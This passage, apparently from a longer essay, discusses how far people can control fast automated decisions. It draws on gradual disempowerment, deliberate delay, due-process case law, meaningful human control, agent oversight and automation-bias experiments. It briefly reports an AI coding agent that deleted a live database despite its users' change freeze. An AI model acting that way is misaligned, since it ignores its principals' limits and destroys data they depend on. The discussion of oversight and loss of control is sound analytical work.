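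Danaher's case depends less on whether ordinary citizens can follow a decision than on whether accountable experts can. Few citizens can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, but many accept its decisions anyway, because elected politicians set its mandate and can change it. That works as long as somebody who answers to the public understands the decisions. If the bank's own economists could not explain why a program had raised rates, the politicians would have little to go on in deciding whether to change the mandate.

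### Handovers that add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society as a whole even if no single AI system escaped human control. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to staff armies and offices, and companies depend on workers and customers. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions can manage with less human cooperation, and people lose a form of influence that doesn't depend on voting.

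Each handover of control may make sense for whoever makes it. A company that keeps people in charge of its purchasing may lose business to one that lets a program do it faster and more cheaply. Losses of influence can also reinforce one another. People with less economic power have less political influence, so they are less able to pass laws that protect their economic position. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the resulting loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

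The time to irreversibility seems unusual in this case. Any one company could reverse its decision within a year or so, but the point of no return, if there is one, depends on the combined effect of thousands of such decisions. Each company sees only a small part of that total, and nobody is responsible for monitoring all of it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone. Its argument also depends on people failing to use the power they still have. They could vote for laws that reserve certain decisions for humans, or tax the companies that gain most. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between companies and between states makes such measures hard to adopt and keep. Stock markets provide some evidence on how far rivals can agree to slow down.

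The paper supports the claim that companies tend to give up control, even though keeping it might be well worth the cost for everyone together. Keeping people in charge is costly for each company, and none can bear that cost alone.

Wiener had a more personal explanation for abandonment. He thought people want to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision, and can shift it to a machine that they don't fully understand but that seems objective. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, so that each can believe someone else fired the fatal shot. In U.S. News & World Report he called the unwillingness to decide "laziness or cowardice". He had no data on how common it was. If he was right, making a named official answer for each decision would help. It would do little about competition, since the official's employer would still lose business to faster rivals.

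### When abandoned control becomes impossible

People may lose little at first by giving up control, but it can become hard to recover later. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose the program decides every case for fifteen years, and by then most of the officials who knew how to assess a claim have retired. If the program turns out to be treating some group of applicants wrongly, the office can't simply hire 278 reviewers, because hardly anyone is left to train them. The office could once have kept human review just by paying reviewers' salaries, but restoring it might now take years, and applicants who need a correct decision this month will not get one. For them, it has become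 true that nobody can review the cases, although it was false when the office gave up the reviews.

The office could prevent much of this with its current staff by setting aside 5% of its cases, or 500 a day, for reviewers to decide without seeing the program's answer. At ten minutes each, these cases would occupy 14 of its 20 reviewers. The reviewers would stay in practice, and whenever their decisions differed from the program's, the office would have a reason to find out why.

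## The case that deliberation can outrank efficiency

A benefits office that sets aside 500 cases a day for its reviewers pays 14 people to do what its program could do in seconds. On a narrow view of efficiency, the office pays them in case the program goes wrong. Others think the reviewers' deliberation would be worth paying for even if the program never went wrong. For at least some decisions, they deny step 5 of the argument, that the benefits of speed are worth the control people give up.

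Susser laid much of the groundwork for this position in "Decision Time" (2022). He argues that speed is not neutral, though he does not call it bad. Making a decision faster, in his view, can also change the evidence behind it, its purpose, and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

### A message that looks like a threat

Susser gives the example of a social network's moderation program that deletes the message "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" within a tenth of a second. Later posts would have shown that the recipient was a friend who had just lured the sender to a surprise party. More computing power might not have helped, because the evidence that the message was a joke didn't exist yet when the program deleted it.

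Susser calls this dimension of speed duration, meaning how long a decision takes, and compares it with how long the activity being judged takes. A driver breaks the speed limit in an instant, so nothing is lost when a camera judges in an instant. It takes longer to tell what a conversation is about, and a teacher's effect on a class develops over months. Susser also lists technical weaknesses in the language software of 2022. Later programs have reduced many of these, but evidence that arrives late is a problem for any program.

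Waiting has limits too. Susser admits that friends who understand each other may never explain the joke. If the threat is real, the recipient is in danger while the platform waits. A platform could hide the message from strangers for an hour and then review it again, which would barely affect the two friends.

### How early and how often to judge

A fast program can prevent an act that a slower authority could only punish afterwards. Banks halt suspicious payments before the money leaves, and US lawmakers have proposed cars that won't start if the driver has drunk too much. Susser calls this dimension timing. He takes three worries about rules that nobody can break from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. If a rule contains a mistake, perfect enforcement applies the mistake every time. Perfect enforcement also removes a check on government power. And sometimes even the supposed victim doesn't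 want the rule enforced, like a musician who enjoys the publicity when fans share a song.

How often a system judges someone matters little when the question is whether that person has broken a rule. An ankle monitor that checks its position every second gives the same sort of answer as one that checks every minute, only sooner. Frequency matters more for a credit score, which assesses a person's conduct over a long period. Susser writes that borrowers could once expect roughly monthly updates, but that credit bureaus now adjust scores constantly. This leaves borrowers less time to correct a mistake before it affects their score. A borrower who forgets a bill on the 3rd and pays it on the 10th might have escaped notice under monthly scoring.

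Susser's fourth dimension, lived time, is how people experience fast algorithmic decisions, and he says he can only speculate about it. His main point is that people need time to understand a decision before they can accept it, learn from it or challenge it. If a credit score changes forty times a month, a borrower can hardly work out which purchase lowered it.

### Who pays for the speed

Susser then describes four effects of changing the pace of decisions. The first is that it disrupts existing norms about how fast something should go. Americans want criminal trials to be speedy and legislation to be slow, so software that sorts documents for lawyers may be welcome in court, while a program that hurried a bill through the Senate might defeat the Senate's purpose. Disruption can be an improvement if the old pace was unjust.

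Re-calibration is a change in the balance between values. An organisation can make this change without openly deciding to. Susser cites Virginia Eubanks's account of Indiana's attempt to automate welfare enrolment. The state's contract measured how quickly call centres responded but not whether they reached the right decision, so workers had a reason to close cases early.

Displacement moves work and delay to another part of the process, where they are harder to see. Social media companies saved time by automating the removal of posts, then had to build slow appeal procedures when users protested. Suppose the benefits office lets its program decide all 10,000 daily cases, the program wrongly refuses 500 people, and each of them brings an appeal that takes 90 minutes. Those people would now be the ones waiting, and their appeals would occupy 125 reviewers. Reviewing every case would take 278,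 so the program still saves labour, but less than it first appears to.

The last effect concerns what Susser calls temporal fairness, or who benefits from speed and who is harmed by it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Facebook gave politicians and celebrities a slower review by better-trained staff before deleting their posts, while ordinary users got a quick review. Facebook was worried about bad publicity, but its choice suggests that it thought slow review made fewer mistakes and was worth the money for some people. Similarly, lenders install devices that can disable a car as soon as a payment is late, mainly in the cars of people with poor credit, while other borrowers get time to pay.

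### Why legislatures are slow

The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that technology, social change and the pace of everyday life have all accelerated. In Susser's summary of Rosa, governments therefore have more decisions to make and less time for each, which weakens their ability to shape society democratically.

The political theorist William Scheuerman applied a similar idea to the separation of powers. According to Rhuthmos' notice of his 2004 book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, the executive was meant to act quickly, and legislatures and courts to deliberate. Scheuerman argues that when events speed up, power moves to the branch that can keep pace, so legislatures lose influence even if nobody sets out to weaken them. Legislatures are slow partly so that laws will last and people can plan around them.

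A law passed in a hurry can also stay in force for years. Susser mentions the authorisation of military force that the US Congress passed within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Almost two decades later, presidents could still use it to justify military action abroad.

Scheuerman and Rosa wrote about much more than algorithms, but automation could add to the imbalance they describe. A program can help a ministry decide 10,000 cases in a day. It can also summarise a bill for members of parliament, but it can't debate for them, because a debate consists of people listening and replying to one another.

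It is harder to say how much power has shifted because of speed, because executives have also grown stronger through wars, party discipline and the expansion of the state. In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on democracy and acceleration, van Kersbergen writes that Rosa's theory is rich but lacks causal and empirical precision. Legislative delay is also not always good. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* defends the time that public debate and judicial control require, but says that a sluggish response to a pandemic would amount to a crime.

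### Delay by design

Engineers sometimes slow a system down on purpose. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), Ohm and Frankle define such a system as one that solves a basic problem less efficiently than it could because it is also solving a related "enhanced" problem that involves some human value.

A smartphone's basic problem is to let its user in, and the enhanced problem is to let in a forgetful owner but not a thief. At one guess per second, a thief can try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under three hours. If the phone imposes a one-minute wait after each wrong guess, the same search takes about a week, while an owner who mistypes once loses a minute. Ohm and Frankle's other examples include a stock exchange that delays orders and a proposal to make computers solve a small puzzle before sending an email, which would burden spammers far more than anyone else.

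An economist would object that none of this is inefficient, since the phone solves the enhanced problem very efficiently. Ohm and Frankle reply that they use "inefficient" as computer scientists do, and that they want engineers to notice the contrast with the simpler system. The objection is still useful, because a delay that secures fairness or safety doesn't sacrifice efficiency if that value is part of the system's purpose. People who seem to disagree about speed may therefore disagree about what the system is for.

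Ohm and Frankle also want regulators to impose delays, an idea they call the "server on Mars". If a face recognition service took an hour to answer, a predator could not use it in a playground to learn a child's name and win the child's trust, but someone identifying people in old photographs would hardly mind the wait. Regulators could adjust the delay by moving the imaginary server to Neptune for an eight-hour delay or to the Moon for a 1.3-second one.

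The legal scholar Brett Frischmann makes a broader case for friction, meaning a deliberate delay or extra step. Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that removing friction for efficiency has hidden social harms. One of their examples of friction is a pause before a social media post appears. Frischmann and Ohm (2023) add in *Governance Seams* that friction at the boundaries between parts of a system gives people a place to oversee it. For instance, a company may have one department propose a payment and another release it.

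The phone's lockout stops a thief whether or not anyone thinks during the wait, but a pause before posting helps only if the writer uses it to reconsider. Experiments with forced delays suggest that people don't always do so.

### A model of waiting

A simple model can show when further thought is worth its cost. Suppose someone thinks for t minutes before deciding, and the expected loss is

loss = p·e^(−kt)·L + c·t

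Here p is the chance of error if the person decides at once, k is how fast thought reduces that chance, L is the harm an error does, and c is the cost of each minute of delay. The first part of the loss shrinks as the person thinks, and the second part grows. The best time to stop is when another minute of thought would save only as much as it costs, which gives

best delay = ln(k·p·L / c) / k

or zero if k·p·L is no greater than c.

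The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model. Each row after the first changes one of them by a factor of ten.

| Decision | p | k | L | c | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious decision | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | 23 minutes |
| Error does less harm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Delay costs more | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| First answer is more accurate | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | 0 |
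| Thought helps less | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, deciding at once gives an expected loss of 200. After 23 minutes, the chance of error has fallen from 20% to 2%, and the expected loss, including the loss from the delay, is about 66. After an hour, an error is very unlikely, but the expected loss has risen to about 120.

The model assumes that someone is thinking the whole time. When a file sits in a queue for three weeks, the harm from delay grows while nobody thinks about the file, so defenders of deliberation have no reason to defend queues. In the surprise party example, by contrast, waiting lowers the chance of error even if nobody at the company is thinking about the message, because new posts arrive.

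### What the model leaves out

Suppose the office correctly refuses two applicants. One gets a letter a second after applying. The other explains her situation to an official for 20 minutes and then hears the reasons for the refusal. In the model, the second procedure is worse because it costs 40 more and does not change the decision, but many people would still rather be the second applicant.

One reason deliberation can outrank efficiency is that people want a hearing even when it won't change the outcome. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, quoted in *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), writes that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth".

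Hearings may also lead people to see institutions as more legitimate. The psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues have found that people are more willing to obey officials who they think treated them fairly. Huq cites this work but notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence. If Tyler is right, part of the benefit of a hearing comes later, in cases that the model doesn't include.

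Deliberation also helps make officials answerable. An official who has considered a case can say why she refused it, and a superior can hold her to those reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) suggests that giving reasons helps with citizens' worry that the state's decision was unconnected to the facts of their case. It adds that some decisions are too simple to need this. If a video shows a car running a red light, a short description of the incident is enough.

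Putting a price on a hearing and subtracting it from the loss assumes that a large enough saving could make up for denying someone a hearing. People who say that deliberation outranks efficiency may reject that assumption.

### Three meanings of "outrank"

Deliberation outranks efficiency in the mildest sense if it carries more weight. An office might consider a hearing worth an hour of an official's time even if hearings rarely change the result. If the hearing took a week instead, the office could drop it without contradicting itself.

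"Outrank" can also mean that a minimum amount of deliberation comes first. Before the office spends money on answering other people faster, it must give ten minutes with an official to everyone it refuses. After that, further deliberation has no special priority, and the office can weigh an eleventh minute against shorter queues.

Deliberation outranks efficiency in the strongest sense when people may never make a certain kind of decision without it, whatever the savings. Criminal guilt is a plausible example. Huq thinks the US constitutional right to a jury trial would probably rule out a machine's verdict, however accurate the machine.

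An absolute limit on every decision would forbid automatic emergency brakes, so it can only be reasonable for a short list of decisions. A minimum seems a better fit for benefits and housing, where each case matters a lot to one person but the office handles thousands. For a decision such as which advert to display, even a heavier weight may be too much.

### How a court weighs more procedure

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court decided how much procedure the government owes people before ending their disability benefits. Officials had ended George Eldridge's payments after reading his answers to a questionnaire and reports from doctors. He could have a hearing only afterwards.

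The Court weighed how much the payments mattered to the recipient, how likely the existing procedure was to go wrong and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what the safeguard would cost the government. These three factors correspond fairly closely to the model's L for the harm, p and k for the chance of error and the value of more thought, and c for the cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that the evidence in such cases was mostly medical and easy to assess on paper, and that a recipient who won later would get the missed payments back. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, which goes to people with no other means of support. In Eldridge's case, the Court still accepted that the Constitution requires some kind of hearing before the loss of such a benefit becomes final. It treated that hearing as a minimum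 and used the weighing to decide when it should happen and how full it should be.

The Court acknowledged, though, that a recipient might wait more than a year for a final decision. Back payments would not have undone the harm to Eldridge's family. According to Justice Brennan's dissent, they lost their home to foreclosure and creditors took their furniture, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

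Mashaw objected that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. Accuracy is also the only purpose in the model of waiting. On the other side, Huq cites Judge Henry Friendly's warning that resources are limited, so at some point another safeguard costs far more than the benefit it gives people. Both points can be right, because Mashaw identifies a benefit that the Court did not count, but procedure would still use limited resources if the Court counted it.

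### The people who wait

Critics of deliberation say that slowness harms people and protects the status quo. A law that would end an injustice can spend years in committee while the injustice continues. UX Magazine's *Friction Is the Feature*, an interview with the reformer Jennifer Pahlka, describes "rationing by friction" in public services, where the programmes that are hardest to navigate end up serving the people who need them least, because those with the most chaotic lives give up.

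This is a serious objection to friction for applicants, such as forms, repeat visits and handwritten signatures, but a weaker one to friction for officials. A rule that an official must spend ten minutes on a case before refusing it, for example, requires no extra work from the applicant.

A delay also doesn't always have to favour the status quo. The government could have kept paying Eldridge until his hearing, or could make provisional payments to a new applicant whose case takes longer than a month. It would then lose money on people who turned out not to qualify and couldn't repay it, but officials would have a reason to avoid needless delay. This works better for money than for something like permission to carry a gun, where provisional approval could do irreversible harm.

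### Would a better machine be enough?

Another objection is that deliberation is often poor. Langford (2020) asks critics of automated public decisions to weigh machine failures against human ones, and the comparison doesn't always favour people. Huq uses this comparison to argue against the right to a human decision. European data protection law supports this right by letting people object to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that authorities governing most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right.

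Huq begins with a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that seems to support such a right. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. But Huq thinks her story can mislead, because a reviewer who corrects some errors may introduce others.

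Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk score and made its predictions less accurate. In the model, this means k can be negative, so both parts of the loss grow with every minute. He also points to the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that judges had to follow until 2005. Once judges had more discretion, differences between them grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. This evidence is weaker than the override studies because consistent sentences can all be too harsh. Huq grants that disparities alone don't prove an arrangement is flawed.

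Huq also doubts that appeals select the right cases. People with money and education may be more likely to appeal than people whom the machine has wronged, and a reviewer can't easily tell a truthful applicant from a scheming one. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes a similar argument about exam grades set by an algorithm. Huq also doubts that a human hearing is more dignified, since a welfare applicant may prefer an impersonal program to a powerful stranger who goes through their failings.

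He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a program that doesn't rely on flawed data and that meets standards of professional practice, due process, privacy and equality. The fourth row of the table shows the appeal. If the first answer is wrong only 2% of the time, the expected loss without deliberation is 20, compared with 66 for the best human delay in the first row.

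Huq limits the proposal to decisions with plenty of past data and a measurable outcome. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what courts do. Within those limits, he has a strong case against giving everyone a human review merely in the hope of greater accuracy. That case would be even stronger where reviewers have only 43 seconds for each file.

Huq's proposal does less for people whom a good system misjudges. At a 2% error rate, the office's program would still make 200 mistakes a day, and Huq says that a single error isn't by itself a legal or moral wrong. Someone who thinks everyone is owed at least a hearing will answer that those 200 people should get one even if the average result doesn't improve. They may also know things that the program's data leave out. Huq replies that the office should then improve the data, which would help everyone in the same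 position, but the office first has to find out what is missing. He accepts that individual reviews might help reveal such faults, so appeals could help the office keep its program well calibrated.

Calibration also takes deliberation. Huq notes that when an algorithm predicts who will reoffend, its designers usually can't equalise every common measure of false alarms between racial groups, because making the groups equal on one measure makes them unequal on another. More accurate data won't settle which inequality is worse, so somebody has to decide that before the program runs. The program's speed doesn't require them to decide quickly.

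## The case that people can control fast systems before and after they act

When designers decide which kind of false alarm a risk score should avoid, they influence thousands of later decisions they will never see. Step 3 of the argument is that control requires being able to understand each decision and change it in time. People who reject this step think that design choices like this one, together with correction afterwards, can be enough. On their view, people can control an emergency brake even though nobody can stop it once it acts.

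*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave this view its main philosophical basis. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and sets tracking and tracing as the two conditions for controlling it.

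### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The test is whether its behaviour would have changed in the right way if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its results were good only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the snow rather than the animals, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

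Suppose the law denies a benefit to anyone with savings above £16,000, and parliament raises the limit to £20,000. If the benefits office's software keeps refusing people with £18,000, it no longer tracks the law, even if every refusal was correct the day before. The office could discover this before the new limit takes effect by running invented applications through the software.

The reasons can come from people other than the operator. A self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is in a hurry, because the legislators' reasons count too. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, which is why the commander is guilty.

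### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot may have to rely on a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. If the system fails, the pilot may be responsible for failing to make a necessary check before take-off. If the pilot couldn't have discovered the fault, an engineer or inspector may be responsible.

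A system can fail this condition even if everyone means well. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will use it carefully, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that it is outside meaningful human control.

### Why neither condition mentions reaction time

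Tracking concerns how a system's behaviour varies with people's reasons, and tracing concerns what somebody understood, perhaps years earlier. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts both with classic engineering theories, which focus on the causal link between a controller and a machine. An automatic brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds to a child, but not to a plastic bag, may track the driver's reasons better than a sleepy driver with a foot on the pedal. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but may control very little.

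Time still matters indirectly, because people's reasons can change. Drivers' reasons for not hitting children stay the same, so engineers can build them into a car long before it is on the road. An investor's reasons for buying a share can change within a minute of bad news, and a program that still follows its earlier instructions then tracks reasons the investor no longer has. People therefore need to be able to update a system about as fast as their relevant reasons change, which may be much slower than the system acts.

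Other definitions do mention time. Liu and Xu cite one from Boardman and Butcher (2019), which requires that people be able to make informed choices in adequate time to influence the system. A choice about the system's limits might satisfy even that definition. Article 36 is stricter because it demands control over each attack, and anyone who accepts that demand for all decisions will still accept step 3.

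### Supervising a machine

Engineers had a practical version of this idea decades earlier, which Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined it for underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares it to managing staff, where a manager gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary.

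The supervisor of a machine plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the results. These activities differ in how often they happen, so a supervisor may adjust a setting every few moments while monitoring but revise the plan only after a long period of learning. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that nobody can be aware of everything in a complex system at once, so they want the system to show the supervisor only what a particular decision requires and to alert the supervisor when something may need attention.

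Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this scheme to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. They argue that automation weakens monitoring most, since checking every action would cancel the benefit of delegating the work. People can still plan and give instructions beforehand, and learn afterwards.

The main example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students the head has a duty to supervise. Someone reviewing each refusal separately might have approved them all. The problem is much easier to see in a log of the whole week, so review after the fact can catch some mistakes that case-by-case review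 would miss.

### Quarantining a computer or deleting its data

Under the pre-approved range of actions in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a machine would act alone only if the organisation could undo the action soon enough. Two ways of stopping a data leak show how this would work.

Suppose a security program detects that an office computer in a hospital is sending patient records to an unknown address at 50 megabytes a second. An analyst would need ten minutes to investigate, and by then the computer would have sent 30 gigabytes that the hospital could not get back. The program can instead quarantine the computer immediately by cutting its network connection. If the alarm was false, a clerk loses perhaps 20 minutes of work.

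Deleting the computer's data would also stop the leak, but if the alarm was false, the hospital might lose records it needs. Before the quarantine, the time to irreversibility was less than a second, because no record could be retrieved once it left. By stopping the leak quickly, the automatic quarantine gives the analyst all afternoon to decide whether to wipe the disk.

Quarantine and deletion can each be safe or dangerous, depending on the circumstances. Quarantining a computer that monitors patients could do serious harm within minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let a program isolate a live server by itself only if the organisation has a tested, automatic way to restore it. Deletion is reversible if there is a copy that the program can't reach. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite its users' freeze on changes, but a snapshot saved the data. The vendor then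 separated test data from live data, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, instead of relying on firmer instructions.

The number of actions matters too. If five technicians each need ten minutes to restore a computer, they can restore 30 an hour. A faulty program that quarantines 3,000 computers overnight leaves them with 100 hours of work, even though any one quarantine is easy to undo. If the hospital can tolerate an hour of disruption, the program should stop after 30 quarantines and call someone.

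### Is a necessary step better than a power to correct?

Baum and Laux compare a person whose contribution is necessary for a decision to a gate, and a person who can correct a running process to a switch. Although no decision is made without the gate, they argue that a switch may provide better oversight if the person is prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, whereas a clerk who clicks "approve" on every file without thinking provides no oversight. They note that the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and that clicking alone would not meet this requirement.

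This argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of which role works better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers the related hypothesis that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more errors than having someone approve each one.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of the benefits office's 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, and that reviewers with 43 seconds per file catch 5% of the mistakes, or 10 a day. If the same reviewers instead spend ten minutes on each of 720 randomly chosen files, which would contain about 14 mistakes, and catch 80% of them, they will find about 12. Both catch rates are invented. The totals are almost the same, but with ten minutes a reviewer can also look for the cause. If one faulty rule causes half of all the mistakes, about six of the 12 will come from it, and correcting it will prevent 100 mistakes a day.

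However, the audit leaves about 188 people with wrong decisions from that first day. Baum and Laux point out that only someone who steps in before a decision takes effect can change that decision. Limits set beforehand and audits afterwards change the process. Unless the office uses the findings to reopen old cases, its audit protects only future applicants.

### When advance control works

People who set limits in advance are likely to judge well if they considered the situations that later arise, so those situations have to be foreseeable. Designers can make situations easier to foresee by restricting where the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane.

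Designers will miss some situations anyway, and the damage then depends on how long the system runs before it stops:

harm before the stop = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until the stop

Suppose a shop's program starts paying out £25 refunds by mistake, 40 times a minute, so the shop loses £1,000 a minute. The loss could reach £1.44 million if the manager only reads a daily report, but it would be at most £20,000 if an alarm reaches someone who halts the program within 20 minutes.

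The shop could also limit its losses by having the program pause after £20,000 of refunds until a person authorises it to continue. This works even if nobody notices the fault. If the shop can then reverse enough refunds to recover 90% of the money, its loss falls to £2,000.

A stop mechanism has to work in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends drills that measure how long it takes to halt the system, and a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on software an attacker may have compromised. Stopping also has to be safe. For example, it would be dangerous to stop a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

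Finally, information about a problem has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that people in different positions have different information, so someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in its details. An engineer may see a fault but be unable to halt the system, while the manager who could halt it sees only monthly totals. Forwarding everything to the manager wouldn't help. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests for approval come too often.

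Advance control works best when situations are foreseeable, harm is limited, actions are reversible, the system can be stopped, and information reaches someone with authority. A system can be weak on one of these conditions if it is strong enough on others. Nobody can stop an automatic emergency brake in time or undo a crash, but engineers can test the brake thoroughly because its task is narrow, and needless braking usually does limited harm. Crews who set up a missile defence system also have to rely heavily on foresight. If a system faces unfamiliar situations and its mistakes are severe and irreversible, little can make up for the lack of review, and people should slow it down or not use it.

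### Cases that nobody foresaw

Critics say that designers can't foresee every case, and Wiener made this a central worry about machines that nobody can inspect until they have finished. Baum and colleagues reply that people don't need a complete list of cases, because they can state the system's purposes, what it may do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. People can test these instructions in simulations, inspect what the system does in use, and revise it.

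This is a good reply when the first mistake would be tolerable. It also assumes that the machine can recognise an unfamiliar case. The wolf program might not have referred a husky in snow to a person, because the picture clearly fit its criteria for a wolf. A system that hands unusual cases to a person therefore still needs a limit on the harm it can do.

A different problem arises when designers foresee a case but don't know the right answer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons don't always favour a single option, which makes it unclear what a system should track. Suppose two families have equally strong claims to one flat. The housing office could choose a lottery beforehand or leave the choice to an official, but it shouldn't let an accident of the program's design determine the outcome without anyone knowing.

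### Blame without power

Tracing responsibility might also lead to someone who had no real power. Sheridan's *Automation* lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation can alienate people. *Humanwashing* cites the researcher Ben Green's warning that human oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid answering for the harm.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a safety driver was on board. Kozlovski writes that arbitrarily naming the driver or a software engineer as the responsible person would not achieve tracing. That person would need suitable training and a system that made it technically possible to act on the responsibility.

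Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise say that tracing is "much more" than finding someone to blame. They want people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. But their formal statement of the tracing condition mentions only understanding, so an organisation could claim to meet it by training a junior employee who can't change anything. The condition would be better if it also explicitly required the power to prevent harm. One could then check whether the responsible person can alter the limits, get money for repairs and stop the system without asking permission.

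Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable for a result from being at fault for it. They think that whoever sets an agent's limits owes an explanation if the agent does harm, even if that person was not careless, because they had a chance to take precautions beforehand. By the same reasoning, an employee who never had that chance wouldn't owe an explanation, but whoever denied them that chance might.

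### Harm that a remedy can't undo

An audit can't bring back someone a machine has killed, so defenders of advance control would leave irreversible actions to people where possible. This doesn't work when waiting could also cause irreversible harm, as in an imminent car crash. Before a system for such cases is in use, people have to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a late one.

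It also matters who decides that an action is reversible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* refers to a timescale that the organisation can tolerate. That is reasonable when a company quarantines its own computers, but in the benefits office the applicant suffers the harm, as George Eldridge's family did when they lost their home. If the office needs three months to correct a refusal and the applicant will be evicted in one, the refusal isn't reversible for the applicant.

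### Machines that check machines

A second program could review every decision as fast as the first makes them. This may help a lot, but only if the two programs tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the first is wrong in 2% of the office's 10,000 daily cases. If the second misses a tenth of those errors, 20 wrong decisions get through each day, but if the programs share a weakness and the second misses 60%, 120 get through.

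Critics add that the second program needs checking too, as would a third program that checked it. Defenders can reply that the chain can end with a simple rule, such as one that blocks any payment above £5,000, which is much easier to verify than the program it restrains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves people with three tasks that further checking can't take over: deciding what the system ought to do, answering for it and being able to halt it. In the office, someone still has to decide whether 20 wrong decisions a day are acceptable and what the office owes the people affected.

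## Can a person control a decision with seconds to review it?

The benefits office example assumed that reviewers catch 5% of mistakes when they have 43 seconds for each file, and 80% when they have ten minutes. Researchers have measured such rates, though mostly with volunteers doing short, artificial tasks. People catch more of a machine's mistakes when they have more time. But they miss many even with plenty of time, so lack of time explains only part of the problem.

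### Missed events in a flight simulator

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having people do a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a program that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the program could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

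The program failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the program missed 41% of these six, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the program gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and on average the students obeyed about four of the six.

The students with the program seem to have checked the instruments less because it was monitoring the instruments for them. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A shortage of time can't explain the missed gauge events, because a gauge stayed in the red for up to 10 seconds for both groups, and that was enough for the students without the program. Boredom is an unlikely explanation too, since something happened every 40 seconds on average and the joystick needed constant attention. The students also didn't think the program was infallible,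 since they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

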